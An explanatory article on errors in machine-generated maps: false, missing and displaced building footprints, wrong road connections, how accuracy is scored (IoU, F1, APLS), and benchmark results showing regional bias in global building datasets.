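# Safety of machine-generated maps used for navigation and humanitarian response

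## What machine-generated maps are and how they go wrong

In a machine-generated map, software has drawn some or all of the content, usually by running a machine-learning model on satellite or aerial images. Most such maps also include features that people traced from images, surveyed on foot or copied from government records, and the finished map rarely shows which features came from the model. Drivers use these maps to navigate, aid agencies use them to count houses in flood zones, and statistical offices use them to estimate the population of districts whose census is out of date. Some of the content is wrong, and errors that look plausible are the hardest to catch before release.

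### What a digital map holds

A digital map is a database, and the picture on the screen is one way of drawing it. Each object in the database, such as a building outline, a road segment or a place label, is called a feature. ISO's *Geographic information* (2022), the final draft of an international standard on the quality of map data, defines a feature as an "abstraction of real world phenomena", so even a perfect feature omits most of the real object's details.

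Each feature has a position, stored as coordinates. A building footprint, the outline of a building seen from above, is a polygon, and a road is a line through a series of points. Features also carry attributes, such as a name, a speed limit or a shop's opening hours. Roads also need connections, because in most road databases routing software can turn from one road onto another only where their lines share a point. Lines that cross on the screen without a shared point have no junction, which is correct where a bridge carries one road over another but wrong at a crossroads.

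Machines now produce some of this map data. Detection models outline buildings and trace roads, and other models compare images from before and after a disaster to grade the damage. Generative models, which produce new images or text, have begun to write place labels. The increase in scale is clearest for buildings. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025), which presents a worldwide building dataset, reports 0.45 billion buildings in the volunteer-built OpenStreetMap, 1.4 billion in Microsoft's machine-made dataset, 1.8 billion in Google's, and 2.75 billion in its own, which merges these and other sources.

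### Who makes the maps and who uses them

OpenStreetMap (OSM) is a free map database of the world that Steve Coast founded in 2004. Volunteers and some paid company teams maintain it, and it has more than 11 million registered accounts. Navigation apps, researchers and relief agencies use it, and its influence is greatest where official maps are scarce, as Sun, Meng and colleagues note in *A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008–2024)* (2026).

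The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) is a US nonprofit that organises volunteers to map places where disaster has struck or maps are poor. It grew out of the 2010 Haiti earthquake, when volunteers traced fresh satellite images into OSM; the UN, Doctors Without Borders and the US Marine Corps all used the result, according to Pioneers Post's *Mapping a fairer future*. HOT's mappers drew 174 million buildings between 2010 and 2025, according to HOT's *15 Years Mapping Our World Together* (2026). That is about a tenth of the number Google's model has detected. HOT also has an AI tool, fAIr, which suggests buildings and roads from imagery, according to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026).

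The Overture Maps Foundation publishes open map data for companies and public bodies to build on. Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom founded it in 2022, and in July 2026 it announced that it had reached 50 members, including HOT (Overture Maps Foundation, 2026). Members use the data for navigation, local search, ride sharing, insurance and logistics (Linux Foundation, *Open Map Data from Overture Maps Foundation Draws More Industries and Companies*). Overture makes its building layer by conflation, which means merging map data from different sources and removing the duplicates. The layer's coverage therefore depends on what those sources hold (*Global Building Area Estimation Products*, 2026).

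Commercial navigation maps, such as Google Maps and TomTom's, serve drivers, delivery firms and carmakers. Developers often have to buy from several suppliers because each has only part of the data they need, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS, Microsoft, Meta and TomTom launch open map data consortium*. Commercial and open maps also share content. The model behind Google's *Open Buildings*, the free dataset of 1.8 billion detections, also supplies some of the buildings on Google Maps, and Overture combines Google's and Microsoft's machine-drawn buildings with those from OSM. One model's mistake can therefore appear on several maps that a user would assume are independent.

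### The kinds of error

A false feature is a mapped feature that does not exist on the ground. Some false features are misread, meaning the model mistook a real object for a different one. Google gives the example of patches of glacier and bare rock that its model outlined as buildings. Others are fabricated, meaning a generative model or a gap-filling step produced them without any corresponding object. For example, Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’* that a US National Weather Service forecast map showed fake towns in Idaho. The difference matters when tracing the cause of an error. A misread building corresponds to something real in the satellite image, such as a rock, so developers can train the model on more images of rocks.

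An omission is a real object that the map lacks. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, volunteers searched satellite images for settlements with MapSwipe, an app in which at least three people look at each piece of imagery. Uithol (2026), in *Closing the data gap*, compared their results with Overture's buildings for one rural area, Meiktila, and found that only 66% of the settlement areas contained any Overture building. A comparison from one area is too little to support the wording in Uithol's slides and the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Organised Editing/Activities/Myanmar Earthquake 2025*, which implies that the finding holds for rural Myanmar in general. Still, missing about a third of the settlement areas in one district is a serious failure. Some omissions are deliberate. Google left out conflict zones and other sensitive areas to protect the people there.

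A displaced outline has the right shape but is in the wrong place. High-rise buildings are the usual example. Google's model detects the roof, and when a satellite photographs a tower at an angle, the roof appears to one side of the base. The outline is then over the pavement or the building next door.

A feature can have a wrong attribute even when the rest of its data is correct. Overture's June 2026 release updated the "operating status" of US businesses using signals that its members contribute. If an open shop is marked "closed", customers will go elsewhere even though its name and position are right.

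A wrong connection is an error in how roads join. If a model traces a motorway and the lane beneath it as two crossing lines, and later software adds a shared point where they cross, a route planner will treat the crossing as a junction and send cars from one road to the other, even though a bridge separates them. Roads that do meet can also be left unconnected on the map. If their ends are a metre apart, a gap invisible at normal zoom, no planned route will cross between them.

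Outdated content was once correct. According to Pioneers Post, maps made from images taken before a disaster still show the bridges that fell in it. Google warns that its most recent image of some places was several years old. Outdated content can also be a false feature, such as a house that burned down last year but is still on the map.

ISO groups much the same errors under completeness, positional accuracy, thematic quality, logical consistency and temporal quality. Completeness covers both false features and omissions.

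### Why plausible errors are hard to catch

A person or a program can check a feature in two broad ways. The first is to examine the feature alone and ask whether such a thing is possible. The second is to compare it with a source outside the map, such as a newer image, a survey or a resident. The first check takes little effort, and software can apply it to millions of features. It finds outlines that cross themselves, houses in the middle of a lake and towns with gibberish names, but it misses plausible errors because nothing about the feature itself looks wrong. Only the second check can find those, and it requires an image, a visit or somebody's time for each feature.

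Detection models tend to make plausible errors because of how they work. A model learns from real outlines what buildings look like, and a later step often straightens the edges and squares the corners, so a scatter of boulders can come out as a neat hamlet. Size gives little away. Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, tested three global building datasets and found that the false outlines had a median area of roughly 58 to 72 square metres, depending on the dataset. The correct ones had medians of 87 to 115. False outlines are smaller on the whole, but 60 square metres is an ordinary small house, and a filter that removed everything of that size would remove a great many homes. (Some of those false outlines are probably fragments of real buildings, which makes them look more convincing still.)

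Omissions are worse in this respect because there is no feature to examine. A blank patch on the map looks the same whether the land is empty or the model missed a village. According to Uithol's slides, only the comparison with MapSwipe revealed the missing settlements around Meiktila.

OSM has traditionally relied on what *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025) calls the "many eyes" principle, which holds that enough people use the map for somebody to notice a mistake and correct it. That works in a city full of mappers, but less well where a model has drawn ten thousand huts that no mapper has seen. Validators, who check map data after it is drawn and before anyone relies on it, increasingly review features that a machine drew first. *AI-assisted mapping*, from the German geoinformation institute HeiGIT, notes that validators already face more data than they can realistically review,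 and asks whether they sometimes approve the machine's features simply out of trust.

### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

To measure how good a map is, testers compare it with reference data, which is map data they take as correct. They first have to decide when a mapped building counts as the same building as one in the reference. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two outlines overlap divided by the area they cover together:

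IoU = area of overlap / combined area

Identical outlines have an IoU of 1, and outlines that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Balogun and colleagues required at least 0.50 for a match on most of their reference data. If a square hut 10 metres on a side is mapped 3 metres too far east, the overlap is 70 square metres and the combined area is 130, so the IoU is 0.54 and the outlines match. At 4 metres, the overlap is 60 and the combined area is 140, so the IoU drops to 0.43 and the match fails. The test then records two errors, a false building and a missing one, although the model did find the hut. The same 4-metre shift leaves a warehouse 40 metres on a side with an IoU of 0.82, so small buildings have to be mapped much more precisely than large ones to count as matches.

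Precision is the share of mapped features that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that match a mapped feature. If a village has 100 buildings and a model maps 110, of which 88 match real ones, precision is 80% and recall is 88%.

Precision = 88 / 110 = 0.80

Recall = 88 / 100 = 0.88

The map has 22 false buildings and omits 12 real ones. F1 combines the two scores into a single number, their harmonic mean:

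F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.88 / 1.68 ≈ 0.84

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. A model that outlined every bush and boulder as a building might reach a recall of 1.0 with a precision of 0.1. The ordinary average of those scores is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. Overture had the best F1 of the three building datasets that Balogun and colleagues tested, with a median of 0.786 across 135 places.

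There is usually a trade-off between precision and recall. A detection model gives each building a confidence score, and its makers discard everything below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold removes false buildings but also some real ones. If the makers of the village map raise it until 80 buildings remain, of which 74 match, precision rises to 0.93 and recall falls to 0.74. F1 barely changes, from 0.84 to 0.82, even though the map now misses 26 real buildings instead of 12.

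All these scores also depend on the reference data. When Balogun and colleagues tested a settlement map against older reference data, newly built settlements counted as false detections even though they existed.

### The same error, different users

None of these numbers shows how good a map needs to be. ISO explicitly does not define minimum levels of quality, and it notes that people increasingly use map data for purposes its producers did not intend. For example, a building layer drawn for a population estimate may later be used to guide a vaccination team.

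A driver needs the road segments along one route to be connected correctly, because a single wrong connection can end the trip at a riverbank. False or missing buildings beside the road hardly matter to the driver. A high average score for the whole country does not help a driver whose route contains a wrong connection.

By contrast, a vaccination team planning its rounds from building footprints should worry more about omitted hamlets than false ones. A false hamlet leads to a wasted journey, but the team discovers the error on arrival. If the map omits a real hamlet, the children there miss their doses, and quite possibly nobody finds out, because the plan shows every mapped place as visited. Such a team should prefer the first of the two village maps, even with its 22 false buildings, to the second, which has fewer.

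A census office estimating population mostly needs totals, in which false and missing buildings partly cancel out. The first village map is wrong about 34 buildings, yet its count of 110 is only 10% too high. Balogun and colleagues found the same effect at full scale. 3D-GloBFP, the dataset that was worst at finding individual buildings, came closest to the true total of built area. But the errors cancel locally only if they occur in the same places. If the false buildings are in rocky highlands and the missing ones are in crowded river towns, the national total can be nearly right while the highlands get too many clinics and the towns too few.

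## Extracting buildings from satellite images

Software turns a satellite image into building footprints in several steps, and each step can introduce its own errors. *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) describes the pipeline behind the first version of Google's Open Buildings, which mapped 516 million buildings in Africa. Other producers' methods differ in detail, but many follow the same general order.

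### From image to outline

The pipeline works on small square images, or tiles, because a neural network can process only a limited area at a time. Google's training tiles were 600 pixels on a side. Each pixel covered 50 centimetres of ground, so a tile covered a square 300 metres on a side, and the smallest buildings in it were about six pixels wide. The model misses houses that were hidden by cloud or built after the satellite passed. An early version also overlooked buildings beside the black areas where an image ended. Sirko and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the training data and fixed it by adding random black patches to the training images.

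The model learns from examples labelled by people. Google's labellers outlined 1.67 million buildings in about 100,000 tiles. Google told them to ignore small outbuildings such as grain stores, and to use paths and shadows to tell a round thatched roof from a tree. Labelling is hard even with rules like these. *Building Detection from Satellite Images on a Global Scale* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that Facebook's labellers were only about 85% accurate. Google's labellers missed isolated houses in test images from Tuelo in Sierra Leone and Macia in Mozambique. The model scored poorly in both places, partly because when it correctly detected houses that the labellers had missed, the test counted them as false detections.

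Next, a segmentation network gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it resembles part of a building. Google used U-Net, a common design that condenses the image into patterns, then expands those patterns into a score for each pixel. Most misread features begin at this step, when rocks or vegetation get high scores. In *Building Footprint Extraction Model*, the mapping software company Esri warns that its model for Australia outlines false buildings near coasts, where surf and pale sand can look like roofs. In deserts, models often miss real buildings instead. Google's model had trouble finding roofs around Timbuktu in Mali, where they are nearly the same colour as the sand.

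Software then discards pixels that score below a threshold and groups the rest. Google's pipeline assigns pixels that share an edge to the same building. If the high-scoring areas of two houses touch anywhere, the map shows one large house. A big roof crossed by a strip of low scores appears as two smaller buildings. Google's model tended to split large buildings in Cairo.

Google took two precautions against merging neighbours. It shrank every labelled building by one pixel all round before training, so that the model would learn to leave gaps, and grew the detected shapes back afterwards. It also made mistakes near building edges count for more. During training, the network adjusts itself to reduce a total penalty, most of which is:

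L = −Σ wᵢ [yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ)]

For each pixel i, yᵢ is 1 if the labellers marked it as building and 0 otherwise, ŷᵢ is the model's score, and wᵢ is a weight that Google set higher near the edges of buildings. When Sirko and colleagues removed their techniques one at a time, accuracy fell most without the edge weights.

In crowded settlements these precautions can achieve little. A gap narrower than a pixel barely shows in the image. Where labellers could not see the boundaries between houses, they outlined the whole cluster, and the training then treated that cluster as one ordinary building. The model therefore had no examples of correct boundaries in the places where boundaries are hardest to see. (Leaving the clusters out of the training made no difference to performance.)

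A contouring step traces a polygon around each group of pixels, straightens its edges and aligns it with nearby polygons. The last step removes duplicates. Google began with 36 billion polygons, about 70 for every building in the finished dataset, because its images overlapped. It kept the best polygon from each overlapping group, judged by score and image quality. This step also removed some false buildings, because a rock that resembles a roof in one image may not in another.

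Even a well-drawn outline can still be displaced by the camera angle. On flat ground, a roof appears shifted from its base by roughly

displacement = height × tan(viewing angle)

where the viewing angle is measured from the vertical. At 20 degrees, the roof of a 30-metre block shifts by about 11 metres, while the roof of a 3-metre hut shifts by about one. Low buildings are not safe either, because producers also make small errors when they fit the image to the terrain. Sirko and colleagues report that these can move footprints by a few metres, and Esri observed random shifts of about 3 to 7 metres in parts of Australia.

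### Choosing a confidence threshold

Google's confidence score for a building is the average of the scores of its pixels. A boulder that looks like a roof all over therefore gets a high score, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such detections are buildings. Somebody has to check a sample of detections with a given score to find out what share of them are buildings.

Quality checks on Google Maps had produced a sample of about 900,000 images, each with one detected object at its centre. A person judged whether the object was a building and, if so, outlined it. Sirko and colleagues weighted the sample to match the density of their dataset and divided the continent into large cells. For each cell, they calculated the scores above which 80%, 85% and 90% of detections would match a real building at an IoU of 0.5.

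Version 3, the current release, has 1.8 billion detections and also covers South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Google discarded every detection with a score below 0.65. The release comes with the same kind of table, which lists for each cell the three thresholds, the number of buildings that remain at each, and the number of samples behind the estimate. Google advises anyone who wants to add the buildings to OpenStreetMap to start by removing those below the 90% threshold and then have people review the rest.

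The thresholds control false features, but nobody knows how many real buildings they remove, as Sirko and colleagues acknowledge. Every image in the sample has a detection at its centre, so the sample contains no information about buildings that the model missed altogether. The losses are probably worst where houses are built of local earth and stone. These houses look much like the ground around them and tend to get low scores, so a threshold strict enough to remove the rocks will also remove many homes.

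The cells are also very large, averaging about 330,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Germany, because Google's grid divides the globe into only 1,536 of them. Suppose that 80% of a cell's detections are in towns, where precision is 95%, and the rest are in rocky hills, where it is 70%. Precision for the whole cell is then 90%, but 30% of the outlines in the hills are wrong. An agency working in those hills would have to check a local sample and set its own threshold.

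### Microsoft's footprints

Microsoft similarly uses a neural network to mark the building pixels in an image, then converts them into polygons. For its release of 130 million footprints in the United States, Microsoft reported a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 92.4%. In a 2023 study, Gonzales cited Microsoft's lower estimate of 94.4% precision for Africa and noted that Microsoft and Google both reported a recall of roughly 70% there, which would mean that each dataset missed about three in ten buildings. Unlike Google, Microsoft published no confidence values at the time, so users could not choose a stricter threshold.

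These figures describe older releases. Microsoft rebuilt and republished its worldwide dataset in January 2026, according to *Microsoft's 2026 Global ML Building Footprints* (2026).

Independent tests have produced much lower scores than the producers' own. *Benchmarking Open-Access Building Footprints* (2026) compared 11 datasets with more than 200,000 hand-drawn footprints in ten cities, including Durban, Melbourne and Shanghai. Microsoft's median precision was about 0.61 and its median recall 0.51, even though the test accepted matches with an IoU as low as 0.30. Google's data covered only two of the cities and had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.59. Differences in cities and matching rules explain some of the gap, but it would still be unwise to rely on the 98.5% figure when planning in Durban.

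### The World Bank benchmark

The World Bank's benchmark of September 2026, by Balogun and colleagues, tested seven products in 135 study areas, many of them in poorer countries. The reference data came from four sources:

- HOT's mapping campaigns
- building inventories from World Bank projects
- SpaceNet 7, a set of hand-drawn outlines on satellite images
- a University of Edinburgh survey of informal settlements in Cape Town

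The testers removed every polygon smaller than 20 square metres. Each mapped outline could match only one reference building, and a match needed an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.50, or 0.25 for SpaceNet 7.

Three of the products outline individual buildings: Overture, the Global Building Atlas and 3D-GloBFP, which also gives building heights. The table gives the median across the study areas for each measure, so the F1 scores cannot be calculated exactly from the two columns before them. The count ratio is the number of mapped buildings divided by the number in the reference data.

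| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | Count ratio | Error in total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overture | 0.720 | 0.926 | 0.786 | 1.163 | +9.3% |
| Global Building Atlas | 0.533 | 0.721 | 0.564 | 1.167 | +12.4% |
| 3D-GloBFP | 0.462 | 0.449 | 0.458 | 0.904 | −4.5% |

Overture's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because in some places the test may have compared an outline with itself. HOT's reference outlines come from OpenStreetMap, as do many of Overture's. Overture's matched outlines had a median IoU of 0.965 with the reference, which is almost too high for outlines of the same house drawn independently.

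The other four products divide the land into grid cells and estimate either whether each cell contains buildings or how much of the cell they cover. The testers compared them using cells 10 or 100 metres wide.

| Product | Cell size | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error in total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Open Buildings 2.5D Temporal | 10 m | 0.568 | 0.878 | 0.680 | +12% |
| WSF Tracker | 10 m | 0.485 | 0.796 | 0.568 | +172% |
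| Google Open Buildings 2.5D Temporal | 100 m | 0.651 | 0.995 | 0.782 | +17% |
| Microsoft TEMPO | 100 m | 0.703 | 0.995 | 0.821 | +15% |
| GHSL (European Commission) | 100 m | 0.727 | 0.978 | 0.813 | +54% |
| WSF Tracker (German Aerospace Center) | 100 m | 0.888 | 0.974 | 0.904 | +185% |

The scores at 100 metres are high because the test is easy. A cell of that size counts as built-up if it contains 20 square metres of building, which is 0.2% of its area. WSF Tracker maps the extent of settlements, including the land between houses, so it can have the best F1 and still show almost three times the true building area. An agency can use it to check whether there is a village in a valley, but not to count the houses.

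In all three footprint datasets, small outlines were the most likely to have no match in the reference data. Among mapped buildings of 20 to 40 square metres, 71% of Overture's, 78% of 3D-GloBFP's and 81% of the Global Building Atlas's were unmatched. Some of these are rocks or trees. Others may be real buildings mapped slightly out of place, since a small displacement is enough to spoil the match of a small building. Balogun and colleagues also suspect that some are fragments of larger buildings, or small structures missing from the reference data. Image resolution also matters. The Global Building Atlas fills gaps in its other sources with its own detections from images with 3-metre pixels. A house of 60 square metres covers about seven of those pixels, compared with 240 in Google's 50-centimetre images.

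### Unmatched outlines are not all false

Subtracting precision from 1 gives the share of outlines that match no building in the reference data, which is 28% for Overture. This is not the share of buildings that do not exist, because an unmatched outline may show a real building that is drawn in the wrong place, newer than the reference data, missing from it, or split or merged by the model.

Splitting a building into several outlines, or merging several buildings into one, can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model draws a house of 120 square metres as three pieces of 40. Each piece has an IoU of 0.33 with the house, so the test records three false buildings and one omission, although every piece lies on a real roof. If the model instead draws one outline around three adjoining houses of 60 square metres each, the test records one false building and three omissions.

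*Benchmarking Open-Access Building Footprints* compared Google's and Microsoft's building outlines with reference data, both by individual building and by area. Measuring by area raised Google's precision from 0.32 to 0.69 and Microsoft's from 0.61 to 0.79. About two-thirds of Google's outlines had no match, but less than a third of the area they covered lay outside real buildings. Some of that area comes from outlines of real buildings that were drawn slightly too wide or a few metres off. New construction explains little of the mismatch, because the reference data left out blocks where anything had been built or demolished between the dates of the images.

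A gap in dates between a map and the reference image affects measured accuracy more in growing towns. Balogun and colleagues retested WSF Tracker with the observation closest in time to each reference image, and its F1 rose by 0.06 on average and by 0.35 in one study area. They did not have the data to repeat this for the other products.

Someone has to inspect the unmatched outlines directly to find out how many are false features. Google did something similar with a sample of 900,000 images, in which a person judged whether each image showed a building, and about one in eight showed something else. Some of the detections in the sample came from sources other than Open Buildings, so this figure is not the error rate of Open Buildings.

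### Small, rural and informal buildings

*Global Building Area Estimation Products* avoids the matching problem by comparing the total building area in each grid cell. Its reference data is 1.49 million buildings that analysts labelled by hand on images from every inhabited continent except Europe. On 77-metre cells, Overture underestimated building area by 20%, the Global Building Atlas by 12% and TEMPO by 7%, while GHSL overestimated it by about 25%. Part of the apparent underestimation comes from the labels, which include visible walls as well as roofs.

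The regional differences are harder to explain away. R² is 1 if a product predicts every cell perfectly and 0 if it does no better than assigning every cell the average. Overture, TEMPO and the Global Building Atlas had R² values between 0.81 and 0.92 in the Americas and Oceania, but only 0.57 to 0.77 in Africa and Asia. GHSL scored −0.37 in Africa, worse than assigning the average everywhere, and overestimated the building area there by 131%. Overture missed 37% of the building area in Asia. In the most densely populated urban cells, where many informal settlements are, it missed 25%.

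This seems inconsistent with the World Bank's finding that Overture overestimates building area by 9%. The choice of places probably explains much of the difference. HOT's volunteers had already mapped many of the World Bank's study areas, and Overture includes their work. The hand-labelled images cover many places without such a mapping campaign.

*Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compared machine-drawn buildings with OpenStreetMap in five cities. Where the outlines overlapped, their shapes agreed best in the two rich cities, with a mean IoU of 0.84 in Houston and 0.68 in Berlin, compared with 0.56 in Accra, 0.52 in Nairobi and 0.46 in Caracas. The machine-drawn outlines were Microsoft's, except in Berlin, where the study combined Google's and Microsoft's data.

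The completeness figures need more care. Only 3.5% of Microsoft's outlines in Caracas overlapped a building in OpenStreetMap, but even a perfect model would have had few matches, because OpenStreetMap held only 12,395 buildings in the city, against Microsoft's 179,303 and Google's 387,049. The reverse comparison is more informative. In Caracas, 59% of the OpenStreetMap buildings had no Microsoft outline over them, which suggests omissions. The figure was 11% in Houston but 55% in Berlin, so a city's wealth is not the whole explanation.

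Differences within a country can matter more to an aid agency than differences between continents. In *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024) examined building data from Google, Microsoft, Overture and OpenStreetMap in Tanzania and the Philippines. They tested for "equality of opportunity", here meaning that a real building is equally likely to be mapped whether its district is rich or poor, urban or rural. Accuracy was lower than they expected in both countries, and the widest gap they found was between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, a building's chance of appearing in OpenStreetMap or Overture also varied greatly with its district's wealth and population density. Google's data, filtered at a confidence of 0.7, was more consistent from place to place. The biases differed between datasets and between the two countries, so an agency cannot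 measure the bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

One remedy is to train models on local examples. *GeoAI-based post-segmentation quality validation of building footprints via spatial feature engineering* (2026) cites a 2022 argument that a shortage of local training data holds back footprint extraction more than model design does. HOT's tool fAIr follows this approach, pairing openly licensed aerial images with OpenStreetMap outlines of the same area. *Mapping with fAIr* (Zanchetta, Najjar and Sharma, 2024) reports a test of the tool on about 8,400 images from 25 places in 21 countries, chosen to differ in ways that affect detection. They include a rural village in Indonesia, central Bogotá and the Kakuma refugee camp in Kenya, with metal, cement and shingle roofs and both dense and scattered buildings. Testing such varied places is valuable because an average over all 25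 would be a poor guide to how the tool performs in a refugee camp. However, the OpenStreetMap outlines limit the method. If volunteers have overlooked the small huts in an area, the model learns to treat such huts as background.

A comparison in Dublin weakly supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating GeoAI-Generated Data for Maintaining VGI Maps* (Niroshan and Carswell, 2025) tested two models against Ireland's national survey. The model trained on the survey's own outlines and aerial photographs reached 88% completeness, and the one trained on OpenStreetMap outlines and Google Earth images reached 79%. The images and the outlines both differed, so either could explain the gap. Neither model appeared to omit any buildings, but the comparison could easily have overlooked buildings that both missed, because it started from the machine-drawn outlines and looked up the official buildings at their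 coordinates.

### Newer models and sensors

Recent work concentrates on the hardest cases. *Mapping Rio de Janeiro's favelas* (2025) found that CROMA, a large network pre-trained on satellite images, detected the city's informal settlements better than a large network pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Separating the houses inside a settlement is harder, and *Building and Road Recognition in Dense Urban Informal Settlements* (2026) provides a dataset and benchmark for that task. *LoDEOT* (2026) addresses the displacement of building outlines in images taken at an angle.

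Laser scanning from aircraft avoids much of the displacement problem because it measures the position and height of surfaces directly. *PCFootprint* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first large public dataset for extracting building footprints from such scans, with 3,000 tiles set aside to test how well models transfer to new regions. But an aircraft has to fly over the area, so the method is least practical in remote districts and conflict zones, where good maps are often scarcest.

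TEMPO offers less detail but uses newer images. It estimates building density and height every three months from 2018 to mid-2025, in cells of about 77 metres, and it had the smallest overall error in total area of the four products in *Global Building Area Estimation Products*. A three-month-old map can include a camp that a two-year-old map lacks. However, TEMPO's developers acknowledge that it inherits regional biases from the Google and Overture building data they trained it on. It can also miss small or isolated buildings.

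## Extracting roads and building a network that can be routed

A road network has to be more accurate than a building map because one wrong or missing link can spoil a whole route. A building map that is 99% accurate would be excellent for almost any purpose. But if a model draws 99% of road links correctly and its errors fall at random, a route of 50 links has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of being intact.

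Roads are also harder to see from above. They are long and thin, so a tree or a shadow can interrupt them at many points. Satellite images are flat, so a bridge over a motorway looks much like a crossroads. In *LineGraph2Road*, Wei, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe these as two of the main obstacles to extracting a usable network.

### From image to network

Many road extraction systems begin, like building extraction, with a segmentation network that scores every pixel. The high-scoring pixels form a road mask. The mask is still only an image, and a route planner needs a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Van Etten (2019), in *City-Scale Road Extraction from Satellite Imagery v2*, gives the settings for each step of the conversion:

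1. Software smooths the mask over about 2 metres and removes specks and holes smaller than 30 square metres.
2. A thinning step wears each road down to a line one pixel wide, which runs roughly along its centre.
3. Another program turns the lines into a graph. It places a node wherever lines meet or end, and records the length of each edge between nodes.
4. Software deletes dead-end stubs shorter than 3 metres, which thinning tends to leave where the mask has a ragged edge. In city-sized images it also deletes isolated pieces with less than 80 metres of road.
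5. Where a road ends within 6 metres of a node that it is not connected to, software adds a link.
6. Each edge receives a speed, from which the route planner calculates travel time.

Thinning turns overpasses into false junctions. The mask contains no heights, so two roads that cross at different levels form a simple cross. Thinning reduces the middle of the cross to a point, which becomes a junction in the graph. Van Etten lists overpasses and slip roads among the cases that the pipeline still handled badly.

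The model also predicts driving speeds. Van Etten labelled the training roads with a safe speed based on their type, surface and number of lanes. A three-lane motorway got 65 miles per hour, a one-lane residential street 25 and a one-lane dirt track 15. The model learned to sort road pixels into seven speed bands, and software averaged its predictions along each edge. A wrong speed can change the route even when the road is mapped in the right place. For example, if the model predicts a main road's speed for a farm track, the planner will send through traffic down it.

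### Joining ends and inventing links

Joining road segments is necessary because even a good mask has many breaks. Van Etten measured how much each step helped, using a score from 0 to 1 for how well routes on the extracted network match the real ones. A graph taken straight from a simple model's mask scored 0.56. Cleaning the mask raised the score to 0.66, and closing larger gaps using each road's direction and length raised it to 0.72. Switching to a stronger neural network then added 0.05, about a third of what the repairs had added.

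The same repairs can add roads that don't exist. Suppose a rule joins any two road ends less than 6 metres apart. If two lanes end opposite each other on the banks of a canal 5 metres wide, the rule joins them and adds a false bridge to the map. If a tree hides 8 metres of a real lane, the rule leaves the gap open. Raising the limit to 10 metres would close that gap but would also add false bridges over wider canals. Walls are a worse problem, because two streets can end on either side of a garden wall that barely shows from above, with a gap so short that any useful limit would close it.

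Some systems search for a connecting path instead of applying a fixed limit. Facebook's *How AI applied to HighRes Satellite Imagery can help OSM Mappers?* describes an early version of the company's method, which extracted road segments from the mask, joined them with a shortest-path algorithm and trimmed whatever remained disconnected. This trimming will remove a real village street if trees hide the only place where it meets the main road.

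Newer models learn which road ends to join. *Towards Satellite Image Road Graph Extraction* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAM-Road++, which relies partly on the assumption that if a straight road is visible beyond both ends of a gap, it probably continues through the gap. The model therefore samples the road mask between the two ends and along the line extended past each of them. This works well where a row of trees hides the road. But roads also line up on opposite banks at a ferry crossing, or where a flood has carried away the bridge, and there the assumption favours a false link.

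These models can also bridge much longer gaps than the 6-metre rule. LineGraph2Road evaluates possible links between points up to 64 metres apart, which is enough to cross a fair-sized river. It accepts a link based on evidence in the image, not distance alone.

*Beyond Endpoints* (Guan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found that models which judge a link mainly by its two ends tend to draw false shortcuts, because two points on different tracks can both look like road while the ground between them is open field. The paper's model, MaGRoad, samples the road scores at 32 places along the straight line between the ends, then calculates their average, their variation and a figure that gives extra weight to the lowest scores. On unpaved roads this raised the route score from about 0.70 to 0.73. A low road score is still ambiguous, because dense leaves and open water can both produce one, and a road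 may run under the leaves.

### Scoring a network by its routes

Pixel scores are a poor guide to whether a road network can be used for routing. *SpaceNet* (Van Etten, Lindenbaum and Bacastow, 2018), which describes a set of labelled satellite images and the public competitions built on it, compares two road masks. One has the wrong widths but no breaks, and its pixel F1 is 0.82. The other has the right widths and a higher F1 of 0.95, but a gap in the road prevents routing along it. *Centerline-Guided Multi-Class Road Surface Segmentation*, a 2026 paper on mapping road surfaces, also notes that surface overlap does not measure connectivity.

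For their road competition, Van Etten and colleagues devised average path length similarity (APLS), which compares the shortest routes on two networks. Software places test points at junctions, at road ends and every 50 metres along the roads of the reference network. It finds the matching points on the machine-made network, which must lie within 4 metres, and then calculates:

C = 1 − (1/N) Σ min{1, |L(a,b) − L(a′,b′)| / L(a,b)}

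Here L(a,b) is the length of the shortest route between points a and b on the reference network, L(a′,b′) is the length of the matching route on the machine-made network, and N is the number of routes. Each route's error is the difference between the two lengths divided by the reference length, capped at 1. A route missing from the machine-made network also counts as an error of 1.

Suppose the model misses a bridge 20 metres long, and a route that is really 10 km becomes a detour of 30 km. The error is

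|10 − 30| / 10 = 2, capped at 1

so the route counts as a complete failure. Now suppose instead that the model invents a 20-metre bridge, and a route that is really 30 km shrinks to 10 km. The error is

|30 − 10| / 30 = 0.67

In a network with 100 km of road, 20 metres is 0.02% of the length, so a pixel score would barely register either mistake.

The missing bridge receives a larger penalty than the false one in this first comparison. APLS then repeats the comparison with the machine-made network as the reference and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. The second comparison catches false roads that the first would overlook. It also reverses the penalties, giving the false bridge 1 and the missing bridge 0.67. If 40 of 100 routes use the bridge and the other 60 are perfect, C is 0.60 in one direction and 0.73 in the other, and APLS is 0.66 whether the bridge is missing or false.

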